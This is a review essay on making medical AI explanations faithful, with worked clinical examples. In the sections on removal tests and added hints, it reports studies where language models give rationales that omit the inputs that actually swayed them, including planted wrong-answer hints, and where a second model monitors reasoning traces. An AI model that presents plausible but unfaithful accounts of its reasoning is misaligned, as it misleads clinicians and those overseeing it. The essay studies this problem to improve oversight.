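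Standard headings can also lose the order in which the illness developed. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two imagined patients, one getting worse and the other recovering, whose measurements match at one moment. A model that uses only those measurements will make the same prediction for both. Although the order in which a doctor reads the findings should not affect the diagnosis, the order in which they appeared in the patient is evidence. A display can show that order by printing "troponin 20, then 90" instead of just the latest value.

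Attribution scores have another limitation, which is that they don't directly show which findings separate the diagnosis from its rivals. Marro, Collias and colleagues (2023), in *On the Automatic Assessment of Natural Language Expert Explanations in Medicine*, developed a scoring method that does. They designed it to judge the reasons that doctors gave in 206 exam cases, using a database of diseases and how often each symptom occurs in them. The main rules are:

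- a symptom of the correct disease gets one point, and another if more than 70% of patients with the disease have it;
- a symptom that only the correct disease causes gets two extra points if fewer than 30% of patients have it;
- a symptom that a rival disease also causes loses a point;
- a symptom that the patient does not have gets a point if it is common in a rival disease, because its absence counts against that rival.

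The last rule gives credit for absent findings, which doctors mention in a good case presentation but a list of positive findings would omit. One weak step is translating a doctor's words into the database's standard terms, since the right term was among the top five suggestions only 53% of the time. The method must also be given the correct diagnosis. To explain an AI's output, a developer would have to substitute the AI's leading diagnosis, and the method would produce a neat list of distinguishing reasons even if that diagnosis were wrong.

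### Checking for critical symptoms

Doctors treat some findings as sufficient for a diagnosis. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, call these *critical symptoms* and propose a way to check whether a model relies on them. Their check concerns the weight of the findings, not the order in which a doctor reads them.

Their tool is the *abductive explanation*, a set of findings that guarantees the model's output whatever the patient's other findings are, and from which nothing can be removed without losing the guarantee. Suppose a simple model gives 3 points for a raised troponin, 2 for a change on the electrocardiogram, 2 for pain spreading to the right arm and 1 for sweating, and reports a heart attack at 5 points or more. The 58-year-old man has all four findings, and his result has three abductive explanations:

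- troponin and electrocardiogram (5 points);
- troponin and arm pain (5 points);
- electrocardiogram, arm pain and sweating (5 points).

Suppose also, as a simplification, that doctors regard a raised troponin as sufficient. Sonna and Grastien's test removes this critical symptom and checks whether the other findings still guarantee the result. Here they do, so the model counts as "misaligned" with clinical reasoning for this patient. That seems harsh, because the model fails only because the other evidence is strong too. They acknowledge the problem and suggest requiring only one abductive explanation that contains the critical symptom, a looser standard that the man's result would meet.

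The researchers tried the strict test on three types of simple model, using public data on breast tumours and heart disease. They identified the critical symptoms by searching the training data for combinations of findings that occurred only in positive cases, without a doctor's input. The models correctly classified every case with such a combination. But in the breast data, even the best model passed the strict test in only about 14% of the 180 cases. In the heart data, the models passed it in about 86% to 94% of 37 cases, failing in roughly two to five.

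These results are hard to interpret because the labels appear to be reversed. Sonna and Grastien count 357 of the 569 breast tumours as positive, but 357 is the number of benign tumours in this dataset. Their critical combination includes few concave points in the outlines of the cells, which would normally suggest a harmless tumour. The heart data probably have the same problem. If so, the experiment tested whether the models relied on signs of health. The method itself would still work. A doctor reviewing the critical symptoms would probably have noticed the reversal, and Sonna and Grastien say that rules found in data need careful validation.

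The method can also reveal that a model uses findings no doctor would cite. In a third dataset, the models predicted whether people in the technology industry had sought mental health treatment. For two of the three models, being a US citizen mattered in more positive cases than any other input.

### Images

In a *pneumothorax*, or collapsed lung, air collects between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist therefore looks for it near the edges of the lungs, but saliency maps often mark other parts of the X-ray. In *Clinical domain knowledge-derived template improves post hoc AI explanations in pneumothorax classification*, Yuan, Hong and colleagues (2024) restrict the maps to the places where the condition can occur.

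One method starts with a single X-ray on which radiologists have outlined a collapsed lung. A program mirrors the outline onto the other side of the chest, combines the two shapes into a template and enlarges it slightly, because patients differ in size and position. For each new X-ray, the program discards everything in the saliency map that falls outside the template and marks the most important areas that remain, so the doctor sees marks only where a collapsed lung could plausibly be.

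Yuan and colleagues tested the template with two neural networks, three ways of making saliency maps and two sets of X-rays. They used the Dice coefficient to measure how well the marks matched radiologists' outlines. The coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the marks and the outline each cover 1,000 pixels and share 85, the Dice coefficient is 8.5%.

| X-rays | Dice without the template | Dice with the template |
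| --- | --- | --- |
| Main test set | 2.6% to 5.9% | 4.3% to 8.5% |
| Second test set | 1.9% to 4.4% | 3.6% to 7.6% |

The template improved the match in all twelve combinations, nearly doubling it on average. According to Yuan and colleagues, South Korea's regulator requires a match of 20%, and the best result was less than half of that. The template also made the explanation worse when the collapsed lung lay outside it.

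Even random marks would match the outlines better if a program confined them to the correct part of the chest, and the study did not compare its maps with marks confined this way. The template does not change the neural network, so if the network relied on something elsewhere in the image, the filtered map does not show it.

Skin cancer systems can learn the criteria that dermatologists use, as Chanda and colleagues' melanoma system does. Dermatologists first label training images with the features they see, such as an irregular border or several colours. A model then learns to recognise each feature, and the developer can have it base the diagnosis on those features. The doctor sees each feature's name and its location on the skin, which is much more specific than a coloured patch.

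Researchers can evaluate this kind of explanation by checking separately whether the system names the same features as dermatologists and whether it marks the same areas. A doctor can also dispute a single feature, for example by pointing out that the border is regular. This approach requires a great deal of expert labelling, compared with the one outline that Yuan and colleagues needed.

### Asking a language model to reason like a doctor

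Language models can produce a case presentation on request. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking a model to reason in a doctor's style affected its accuracy. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, about 500 diagnostic questions adapted from US medical licensing exams, without the multiple-choice options. Each prompt included two worked examples of the style.

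| Style of reasoning | What the prompt asked for | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary step-by-step | A deduction in steps | 46% | 76% |
| Differential diagnosis | A list of possible diseases, then a choice between them | 38% | 78% |
| Intuitive | Associations between findings and diseases | 48% | 77% |
| Analytic | The bodily processes behind the symptoms | 40% | 78% |
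| Bayesian | A starting probability, updated with each finding | 42% | 72% |

GPT-3.5 did significantly worse with the differential diagnosis and analytic prompts. GPT-4 could adopt any of the styles without a significant change in accuracy. On about 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 scored 34% with the differential diagnosis prompt and 38% with the ordinary one, which was also not a significant difference. Savage and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have reached its answer in some other way and then explained it in the requested style.

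Much of this can be imitation, as the Bayesian prompt shows. One worked example puts the probability of a fat embolism (fat from the bone marrow blocking blood vessels) at 0.05%, then raises it to 5% because the patient has small spots of bleeding in the skin. That implies a likelihood ratio of about 105, but the example gives no source for it. The prompt shows the form of Bayes' theorem but doesn't supply the likelihood ratios needed to make it useful.

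The rationales helped to identify wrong answers. In a sample of 100, Savage and colleagues found false logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.6 for a wrong answer. If GPT-4 is wrong 22% of the time, as it was with the differential diagnosis prompt, then finding a logical error raises the chance that the answer is wrong to about 50%, and finding none lowers it to about 11%. This helps only a doctor who has the time and knowledge to spot the error.

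### Newer language models

Later studies also found that a prescribed structure can worsen a model's performance. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, gave three models 36 textbook cases, with and without an elaborate step-by-step prompt. The prompt raised GPT-4o's score for choosing tests from 31% to 51% but lowered its score for differential diagnosis from 71% to 56%, though few of the study's comparisons were statistically significant. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Open-Source Vision-Language Models on Diverse Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025), most models became less accurate when told to reason before answering. However, *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities* reports an improvement on radiology quiz cases.

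*Reasoning models* work through a problem at length before answering, even if the user doesn't ask them to. In *Enhancing privacy-preserving deployable large language models for perioperative complication detection*, a step-by-step prompt helped general models detect complications of surgery but made no significant difference to reasoning models. This suggests that developers can order a reasoning model's written explanation mainly to suit the reader, with less risk to accuracy, although detecting complications is a narrower task than diagnosis.

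More reasoning does not reliably produce better diagnoses. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that reasoning models did only slightly better than general ones, and the difference was not significant. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, DeepSeek R1 wrote longer chains of reasoning than Gemini 3 Pro but answered fewer open-ended questions correctly (81% versus 89%). R1's errors included circular logic and leaving possible diseases out of the differential diagnosis.

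AI models may be particularly weak at differential diagnosis. The three models in Chai and Zomorrodi's study were nearly perfect at the final diagnosis, when they had all the test results, but clearly worse at listing the possibilities beforehand. *Systematic evaluation of the DeepSeek large language model for clinical diagnostic reasoning* found a similar gap in 29 cases. So an explanation in a doctor's format gives prominence to a step that these models did less well.

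Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, measured how many of a doctor's reasons a model mentions. They collected 14,489 published case reports, in which doctors describe a patient and argue for a diagnosis, and used 897 of them as a test. For each case they calculated

reasoning recall = doctor's reasons that the model also gives ÷ all the doctor's reasons

and averaged the results. DeepSeek-R1's recall was 64%. It found the correct diagnosis in 48% of cases, even though a case counted as solved if any of ten attempts was right. The recall figure is also generous, because the researchers took the reasoning from a correct attempt whenever there was one.

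They then trained three smaller models on the doctors' reasons. On average, recall rose by 41% and accuracy by 29% relative to the starting values. In one case, a man with a liver transplant had developed psychosis. Before training, one model gave only one of the doctors' three reasons and attributed the psychosis to the transplant. After training, it gave all three and correctly diagnosed schizophrenia.

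Reasoning recall ignores the order of the reasons and does not penalise incorrect extra ones. Doctors also write case reports after they know the diagnosis, so a model trained on these reports learns how doctors justify a diagnosis, which may differ from how they reached it.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored ten models on both their diagnoses and their written reasoning. The two scores never differed by 3 points or more in 3,033 results. The researchers say this rules out superficial pattern matching, but that conclusion is too strong. They graded the reasoning by how closely it matched an expert panel's, and a model with the wrong diagnosis could hardly match the panel's reasons for the right one. A model could also find the diagnosis by matching patterns and write good reasons afterwards.

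*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes Dr. CaBot, the most complete imitation of a doctor so far. It imitates the experts who discuss difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Given a new case, it retrieves two similar old cases as examples of expert reasoning and searches a database of medical abstracts up to 25 times. It then writes a discussion of the possible diagnoses, with citations, and presents it as a narrated slide show.

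Five physicians read 62 discussions, half by CaBot and half by the original experts, and correctly identified the author in only 26% of trials. Guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so they had a mistaken idea of how an AI writes. One even found "AI speech patterns" in a human expert's text. The physicians also rated CaBot's discussions higher for quality. These results are strong evidence that the explanations are plausible. CaBot's diagnoses were less reliable in very hard cases. Its first choice was right for six of 26 patients with rare conditions whose referral letters did not mention the diagnosis.

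The same study supports including absent findings. When Buckley and colleagues removed important normal results, such as a scan that showed nothing wrong, from the case descriptions, the models' accuracy fell by 2 to 3 percentage points.

An explanation in a doctor's usual format may not be the most useful. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), radiologists did better with step-by-step explanations than with differential diagnoses.

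### Correcting doctors' reasoning instead of copying it

The framework of Wang and colleagues (2019) starts from common errors in doctors' reasoning and matches them with explanations that might counteract them. For availability bias, for example, the system can show how common each disease is.

Sokol and colleagues argue that most "decision support" gives doctors a finished conclusion that competes with their own judgment. They prefer tools that support doctors' reasoning and counteract premature closure. They attribute most diagnostic errors to faulty judgment rather than missing knowledge, but Norman and colleagues dispute this.

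Miller's proposal, *evaluative AI*, leaves out the recommendation. The doctor chooses which hypotheses to consider, and the system shows the evidence for and against each one. For the man with chest pain, the doctor might select a heart attack and a torn aorta. The system would list the raised troponin as evidence for both, noting that it supports a heart attack more strongly, and a difference in blood pressure between his arms as evidence for the tear. This resembles the side-by-side comparison that the research on order effects suggests, and the doctor sees it without first reading the AI's preferred answer.

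Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for Complementarity*, built a prototype on this principle for thyroid disease. It offers three kinds of information about a patient:

- how much each finding, such as age or a hormone level, supports or opposes a diagnosis;
- how the diagnosis would change if a finding were different;
- similar patients from the data.

The team worked with eight people, two of them clinicians, so the project shows that such a display is feasible but not that it improves diagnosis. A model behind the display also calculates a diagnosis, and if nearly all the evidence on the screen points to one disease, a doctor can easily guess what the model would have recommended.

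### One patient explained in two ways

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has been short of breath for a week. A model starts with a 30% probability that heart failure is the cause, its estimate for an average patient, and raises it to 68% for her. The table shows invented attributions for her seven findings. The attributions are in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) because a simple regression model adds up its evidence on that scale.

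| Finding | Heading | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High natriuretic peptide, a hormone that strained heart muscle releases | Tests | +1.6 |
| Earlier heart attack | History | +0.9 |
| No fluid on the chest X-ray | Tests | −0.7 |
| Wheezing | Examination | −0.6 |
| More breathless when lying flat | History | +0.5 |
| Long-term smoker | History | −0.4 |
| Swollen legs | Examination | +0.3 |

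An explanation by descending attribution would follow the table:

> Heart failure is 68% likely. The reasons, strongest first, are high natriuretic peptide (+1.6), an earlier heart attack (+0.9), no fluid on the chest X-ray (−0.7), wheezing (−0.6), worse breathlessness when lying flat (+0.5), long-term smoking (−0.4) and swollen legs (+0.3).

An explanation in clinical order would use the same scores but add them up under each heading:

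> A 70-year-old woman has been short of breath for a week. She has had a heart attack and is more breathless when lying flat, but she is a long-term smoker. Her history raises the probability of heart failure from 30% to 54% (+1.0). Her legs are swollen, but she is wheezing, so the examination lowers the probability to 46% (−0.3). Her natriuretic peptide is high, although the X-ray shows no fluid. The tests raise the probability to 68% (+0.9).

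A hurried doctor who reads only the first two items of the first version will see nothing against heart failure. The second version lists the smoking and wheezing before the decisive test, and this order may prompt the doctor to consider lung disease.

But the second version makes the tests look slightly less important than the history, although the peptide result is by far the strongest finding. It also suggests that the model's estimate moved from 54% to 46% to 68%, when the model used all seven findings at once. The opening sentence mentions the woman's age and how long she has been ill, neither of which is an input to the model. A developer could keep the clinical order, print each finding's own score beside it, and set the opening sentence apart as background.

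## Would an explanation in a doctor's order be true to the model?

Sorting a model's attribution scores into history, examination and tests doesn't change the scores, so they remain as faithful as they were, although the new order affects which finding the doctor notices first. But if developers leave out the scores that doctors don't expect, or replace the scores with a case presentation written by a language model, the explanation may convince a doctor and still omit what decided the output.

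Clinicians' preferences push developers toward explanations that make clinical sense and are quick to read. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a project in which developers wanted an interpretable model, while clinicians wanted explanations that made clinical sense. For *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), Röber, Goedhart and Birbil interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians, who tended to prefer short charts of importance scores because they could take them in at a glance, though one asked, "is it really then that simple?"

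### What a short list leaves out

A hypothetical model estimates the risk of a blocked heart artery from 43 findings. Chest pain, age and an earlier heart attack make a large difference. The other 40, which include diabetes, smoking and many old blood tests, each shift the log-odds by only 0.05. The model starts from an average risk of 10% and adds up the contributions. Its display shows the five findings most familiar to doctors, which are the three with large effects plus diabetes and smoking.

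| Contribution (log-odds) | Man of 70 with chest pain | Woman of 48 with nausea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest pain, present or absent | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| Age | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Earlier heart attack, yes or no | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Diabetes and smoking | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| The 38 findings not shown | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Total | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Model's estimate of the risk | 86% | 20% |
| Risk from the five listed findings alone | 48% | 4% |

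For the man, the five listed findings account for 2.1 of the 4.0 increase in log-odds, or about 53%. In percentage points, they account for about half of the increase in his risk, 38 out of 76. The list is incomplete, but it correctly shows an increase in his risk.

All five findings on the woman's list lower her risk. On their own they would put it at 4%, but the model puts it at 20%, twice the average. A doctor who sees a warning above five reassuring findings may well decide that the model has made a mistake.

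Choosing the five largest scores instead of the five most familiar findings would not help her, because the three large ones would still be on the list, along with any two of the small ones. The list's length is therefore as much a problem as its medical style. Real models can also depend on many small contributions, as the 224-variable model of heart tests did.

### How Shapley values divide the credit

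If a model simply adds up its evidence, anyone can see how much each finding contributed. Most models are more complicated. For example, a change on the electrocardiogram may count for more when troponin is also raised, which makes it unclear how much of the combined effect belongs to each finding. SHAP divides the credit using *Shapley values*, from game theory.

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is the average amount by which the profit rises when that person joins the colleagues already there. In a medical model, the findings take the place of the employees and the model's output takes the place of the profit:

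φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of finding i, n is the number of findings, and S is a set of findings that does not include i. |S| is the number of findings in S, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only those findings. The sum covers every possible S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the findings in S come before i.

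Two findings can come in only two orders, and each order counts for half. Suppose a model outputs 10% given neither finding, 40% given only the raised troponin, 20% given only the electrocardiogram change, and 70% given both.

| Order | Credit to troponin | Credit to electrocardiogram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Troponin first | 40 − 10 = 30 points | 70 − 40 = 30 points |
| Electrocardiogram first | 70 − 20 = 50 points | 20 − 10 = 10 points |
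| Average (Shapley value) | 40 points | 20 points |

The two values add up to 60 points, exactly the rise from 10% to 70%.

A doctor usually sees the electrocardiogram before the troponin result. An explanation that followed that order would show the probability rising from 10% to 20% with the electrocardiogram and then to 70% with troponin, which makes troponin look five times as important. By Shapley value, it is twice as important. A running total is therefore reliable only when the model adds up its evidence, as it did in log-odds in the heart failure example.

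Exact Shapley values are often impractical to compute. The invented model's 43 findings form about 8.8 trillion different sets, so for most complex models, programs have to estimate the values from a sample.

### Findings that go together

The formula also doesn't specify how to fill in unknown inputs. A model normally needs a value for every input, so "knowing only the troponin" means filling in the others. *Marginal* Shapley values use values from other patients regardless of the known findings, while *conditional* Shapley values use only values that fit those findings.

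Suppose a hospital has two blood tests for the same hormone, which always agree, and a model uses only test A. A high result on test A raises the model's output from 30% to 50%. The marginal method gives all 20 percentage points to test A and none to test B. The conditional method gives 10 to each test, because a high result on test B means test A is high too.

Chen and colleagues describe a real model that predicted deaths without using body mass index. The conditional method still gave body mass index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which did influence the model. Most doctors would find it plausible that obesity mattered, but that explanation was wrong about the model's inputs.

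The marginal method has its own weakness because it tries the model on unrealistic patients, such as a very heavy person with a very low body mass index. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither method is best for everything. Someone studying a disease may want the conditional values, which reflect how findings go together in patients. The marginal values are needed to find out which inputs the model uses, so a faithful explanation, in the sense used here, relies on them.

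### When explanations disagree

LIME is a popular alternative to SHAP. As *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes it, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's data, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. LIME's scores don't have to add up to the model's output, so totals for "history" or "tests" would mean much less than they do with SHAP.

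The two methods can produce quite different lists. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, they shared between one and four of their top five findings, depending on the model and the stage of the disease. A single method's ranking can also change for technical reasons. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that sorting numerical inputs into three bands moved about 5% of SHAP's total credit, although the predictions stayed almost the same. This reordered findings in the middle of the ranking but never at the top. The order of the seventh and eighth findings on a list probably deserves little trust.

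*Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations of models that predict which patients on a Queensland hospital ward will deteriorate. SHAP listed length of stay, oxygen saturation and blood pressure first, while a method for neural networks listed level of consciousness and oxygen flow first. The two five-item lists shared only two entries. The methods explained different types of model, so the choice of method was not the only reason the lists differed.

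One of the two shared entries was the number of times staff had recorded the patient's vital signs. This count partly reflects how closely staff are already watching the patient. It is not a symptom, and no doctor would open a case presentation with it. An explanation limited to recognisable medical findings would omit it, and the doctor would not learn that the model's output partly reflected the nurses' concern.

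Clinicians do not seem to mind much when explanations disagree. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who worked in Australian intensive care, and showed them a prototype that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. In each of two scenarios, they saw a correct alert with two different explanations, each a list of three factors. In one scenario, the first list began with the vital sign that had triggered the alarm and the second left it out. In the other, both lists included the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

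The participants accepted such differences as long as the alert was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and one senior doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Another preferred one of the lists because "it fits with my ground truth", which is a judgment of plausibility. But the researchers deliberately chose cases in which the alert was right, so we can't tell from the interviews whether clinicians would use a disagreement to catch a wrong alert.

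Ten of the 14 also wanted explanations to focus on useful data, such as trends in vital signs, rather than routine figures. One nurse thought length of stay added little, but it came first in two of the three lists in Brankovic and colleagues' study. A developer who hid it to please the clinicians would be hiding the input those two methods ranked as most important.

### Removing a finding that the rationale cites

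Researchers apply the erasure test to a written rationale by removing a finding that it cites and asking the language model the question again.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. For each question, the models gave at most five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the case. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time, and the answer changed in only about 10% of these tests.

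They also found that blacking out a quotation changed wrong answers to right ones at a higher rate than right answers to wrong ones, which they took as likely evidence that the rationales were unfaithful. That comparison is weak because ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct, and every model's overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, six other models each answered 150 questions. Removing a concept the model had cited changed its answer in 23.3% of cases, and in 19.2% of cases where the concept was a symptom. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart. GPT-4o-mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect, but its answer changed only when the heart defect was removed.

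Some of these changes may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated a question without removing anything, the models gave the same answer only 73% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Chance could also explain why, oddly, removing a cited concept changed wrong answers more often (39.8%) than right ones (21.2%). Models may be less certain when they are wrong, and an uncertain model is more likely to change its answer whatever the researchers remove.

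A rationale may be faithful even if the model gives the same answer when a finding it cited is removed. A doctor who diagnoses a heart attack from a raised troponin, an electrocardiogram change and sweating would make the same diagnosis without the sweating, even if the sweating had made the doctor more confident. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a changed answer does not prove the rationale is faithful. The finding may have mattered for a different reason from the one the model gave.

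Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, use a more sensitive test. They ask a model each question 50 times, have another language model remove one finding, and ask the edited question another 50 times. The change in how often the model chooses each answer measures the finding's real effect. They then correlate these effects with how often the model's rationales present each finding as a reason. A perfectly faithful model would have a correlation of 1.

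On 30 medical questions, the correlation was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are older models, and with only 30 questions the estimates are very uncertain (the range for Claude was 0.01 to 0.59). One question was which long-term treatment would be best for a 19-year-old woman who had signs of an eating disorder and had collapsed at cheerleading practice. The table shows three of the findings given to Claude.

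| Finding | Effect on Claude's answers | Rationales that gave it as a reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental state on arrival (alert and oriented) | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

Claude's rationales never mentioned the finding that had the largest effect. A doctor could easily miss this omission, since low blood pressure and a refusal of treatment are sensible things to cite.

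Another way to handle overlapping evidence is to remove all the cited reasons at once. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this for systems that match patients with clinical trials. When a system rejects a patient, one language model edits the patient's chart just enough to remove the stated obstacles, and another checks that nothing else relevant has changed. If the stated reasons were the real ones, the system should now accept the patient.

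### Adding a hint

Removal tests start from what a rationale cites. Researchers can check for omissions by adding an influence and seeing whether the rationale mentions it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* did this with a sentence that named a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

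In a hospital, the hint might be a mistaken diagnosis that staff have copied from one note to the next. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested three reasoning models, which write out a reasoning trace before the visible answer, using 8,627 medical questions and two kinds of misleading sentence. One kind gave invented medical evidence for a wrong option, and the other only stated that the option was correct. They checked what the models mentioned on 1,153 of the questions.

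| | DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the wrong option after invented evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Visible answer did not mention the invented evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Visible answer did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled the models more often than invented evidence did, and they mentioned it less. A model that ignored the assertion had no need to mention it, but that doesn't explain most of the omissions, because 61% to 88% of the visible answers that left the assertion out were wrong. When the misleading sentence contained invented evidence, only 2% to 15% of the visible answers that left it out were wrong.

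The traces mentioned the misleading sentence much more often than the visible answers did. The researchers could read the traces of two models. Between 94% and 98% of gpt-oss-120b's traces mentioned the sentence, as did at least 81% of DeepSeek-R1's. OpenAI does not release GPT-5.4's full trace, so a doctor using it sees only the visible answer. A second language model that read gpt-oss-120b's traces caught 78% of the misled decisions, with false alarms on 5% of normal ones. When it read only the visible answers, it caught at most 32%. The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers wrote the second model's instructions after studying the same data.

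These were multiple-choice questions with one artificial sentence at the end, and real records are messier. Critics also doubt that silence about a hint is a good test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning it. Any short account leaves something out, and an omission is not a false statement. But this omission matters to a doctor who wants an independent opinion, because the doctor needs to know if the AI has merely repeated an old note.

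Asking for a doctor's style of reasoning could make it harder to spot when a model has relied on a diagnosis in an earlier note. A case presentation has headings for history, examination and tests, but none for disclosing this. None of these studies compared formats, so this is only a suspicion, though it fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 could adopt several styles of reasoning with little effect on its accuracy.

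### Is a good justification enough?

Doctors might not do well on these tests either. In their stated policies, the Plymouth GPs gave family history a weight that it rarely had in their decisions. If doctors' explanations are partly reconstructions too, it seems unfair to demand more of an AI.

Alex London is one of the philosophers behind this argument, which Pierce and colleagues illustrate with citrus fruit as well as aspirin. The fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone knew the reason. On this view, what matters is that the AI is accurate. Its explanation can then be a *justification*, meaning evidence for the conclusion that the doctor can check against the patient, rather than a *causal account* of how the model produced its output. (Pierce and colleagues also cite a difference between the cases, which is that aspirin's mechanism stays the same while many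 algorithms change as they receive new data.)

The argument is good when a doctor is checking a conclusion about one patient. The doctor can see that the 58-year-old man is sweating and take that into account, as long as the display does not present the sweating as a reason for CoDE-ACS's score. The display also has to include the strongest evidence against the diagnosis, because a doctor can check the findings it lists but not those that a developer or a language model left out.

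Detecting a faulty model is a different task, and there a justification can do harm. Suppose a hospital buys monitors that record vital signs automatically every few minutes. A model that treats frequent recording as a sign of danger will now raise its risk estimate for everyone on the ward. A language model that has to justify each alert will usually find something, such as slightly fast breathing or low blood pressure. Every justification may be true, but the false alarms will continue. A faithful explanation would list "number of recordings" first for patient after patient, and someone would soon ask why.

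The hospital could also discover the fault without any explanation, by comparing alerts with what happened to the patients. But this takes time, and it would show only that the model was failing, not why. So the people who maintain the model need the causal account most, while a doctor at the bedside can often manage with a justification.

### What a more faithful explanation costs

For a model with attribution scores, the simplest improvement is to add a line summarizing the findings left off the short list. For the woman with nausea, the line "38 other findings, mainly old blood tests: +1.9" would appear below her five reassuring findings. The doctor would see where the warning came from, though not which tests to look up. Naming the findings individually takes much more room. A list that accounted for 80% of the man's total would need 27 entries.

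Developers can also design the model to use clinical concepts from the start. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates concepts that a doctor would recognise, such as pneumonia or heart failure, and then calculates the diagnosis from those concepts alone. The doctor can correct a concept that the model got wrong and see how the diagnosis changes.

A concept bottleneck model, which bases its diagnosis on named concepts, is less accurate if those concepts leave out something that matters. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) studied acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure, in the records of 1,953 intensive care patients. Their basic model used concepts from measurements and earlier illnesses. Performance improved by 8% to 10% when a language model added concepts from the clinical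 notes, such as pneumonia and shadows in both lungs.

Part of that gain may be misleading. One of the added concepts was the language model's overall impression of whether the notes suggested the syndrome. The expert who labelled the patients had also read clinical notes, so the notes may have revealed the correct label.

A similar problem, *concept leakage*, can make these models less faithful than they look. The score for pneumonia might be slightly higher in patients with lung failure for reasons unrelated to pneumonia, and the second stage can learn to use this difference. The doctor then sees a score labeled "pneumonia" that partly reflects something else.

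*ShifaMind* (2026), which presents a model that assigns diagnosis codes to medical records, describes another trade-off. Representing each concept by many numbers instead of one gives the model more capacity, but then nobody can inspect the concept directly. In ShifaMind, a separate component predicts the concepts that a user can inspect, and the diagnosis does not use those predictions. An explanation in clinical terms may therefore not reflect how the model reached its diagnosis.

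If the hospital uses a language model, it could choose one whose reasoning trace it can read, and have a second model check the trace for outside influences. It could also run the removal test on each patient and print the results beside the rationale. For a rationale with five findings, the method of Matton and colleagues would take 300 runs of the model: 50 on the original record and 50 with each finding removed. That may be practical for a difficult diagnosis or a safety audit, but hardly for every patient who comes in with chest pain.

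## How would an AI inherit doctors' biases?

An AI can pick up doctors' biases from the labels it learns to predict, from medical records and other text, from doctors' ratings of its explanations, or from the opinion of the doctor using it.

### Labels

A *label* is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict. In medicine, it is often a doctor's diagnosis or decision, such as whether to order a test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warn in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* that health data measure patients' findings and outcomes imperfectly, so a model can reproduce existing errors and even magnify them.

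Moral hazard here means the overuse that results from paying doctors for each test instead of for healthier patients. In their later study of heart tests, Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe an ideal doctor who tests every patient whose true risk exceeds a threshold set by the costs and benefits of testing. In their account, a real doctor applies the rule to an estimated risk, which may be wrong, and payment for each test lowers the threshold. A model that learns to predict whom doctors test will reproduce both their errors in judging risk, such as giving chest pain too much weight, and the effect of the payment.

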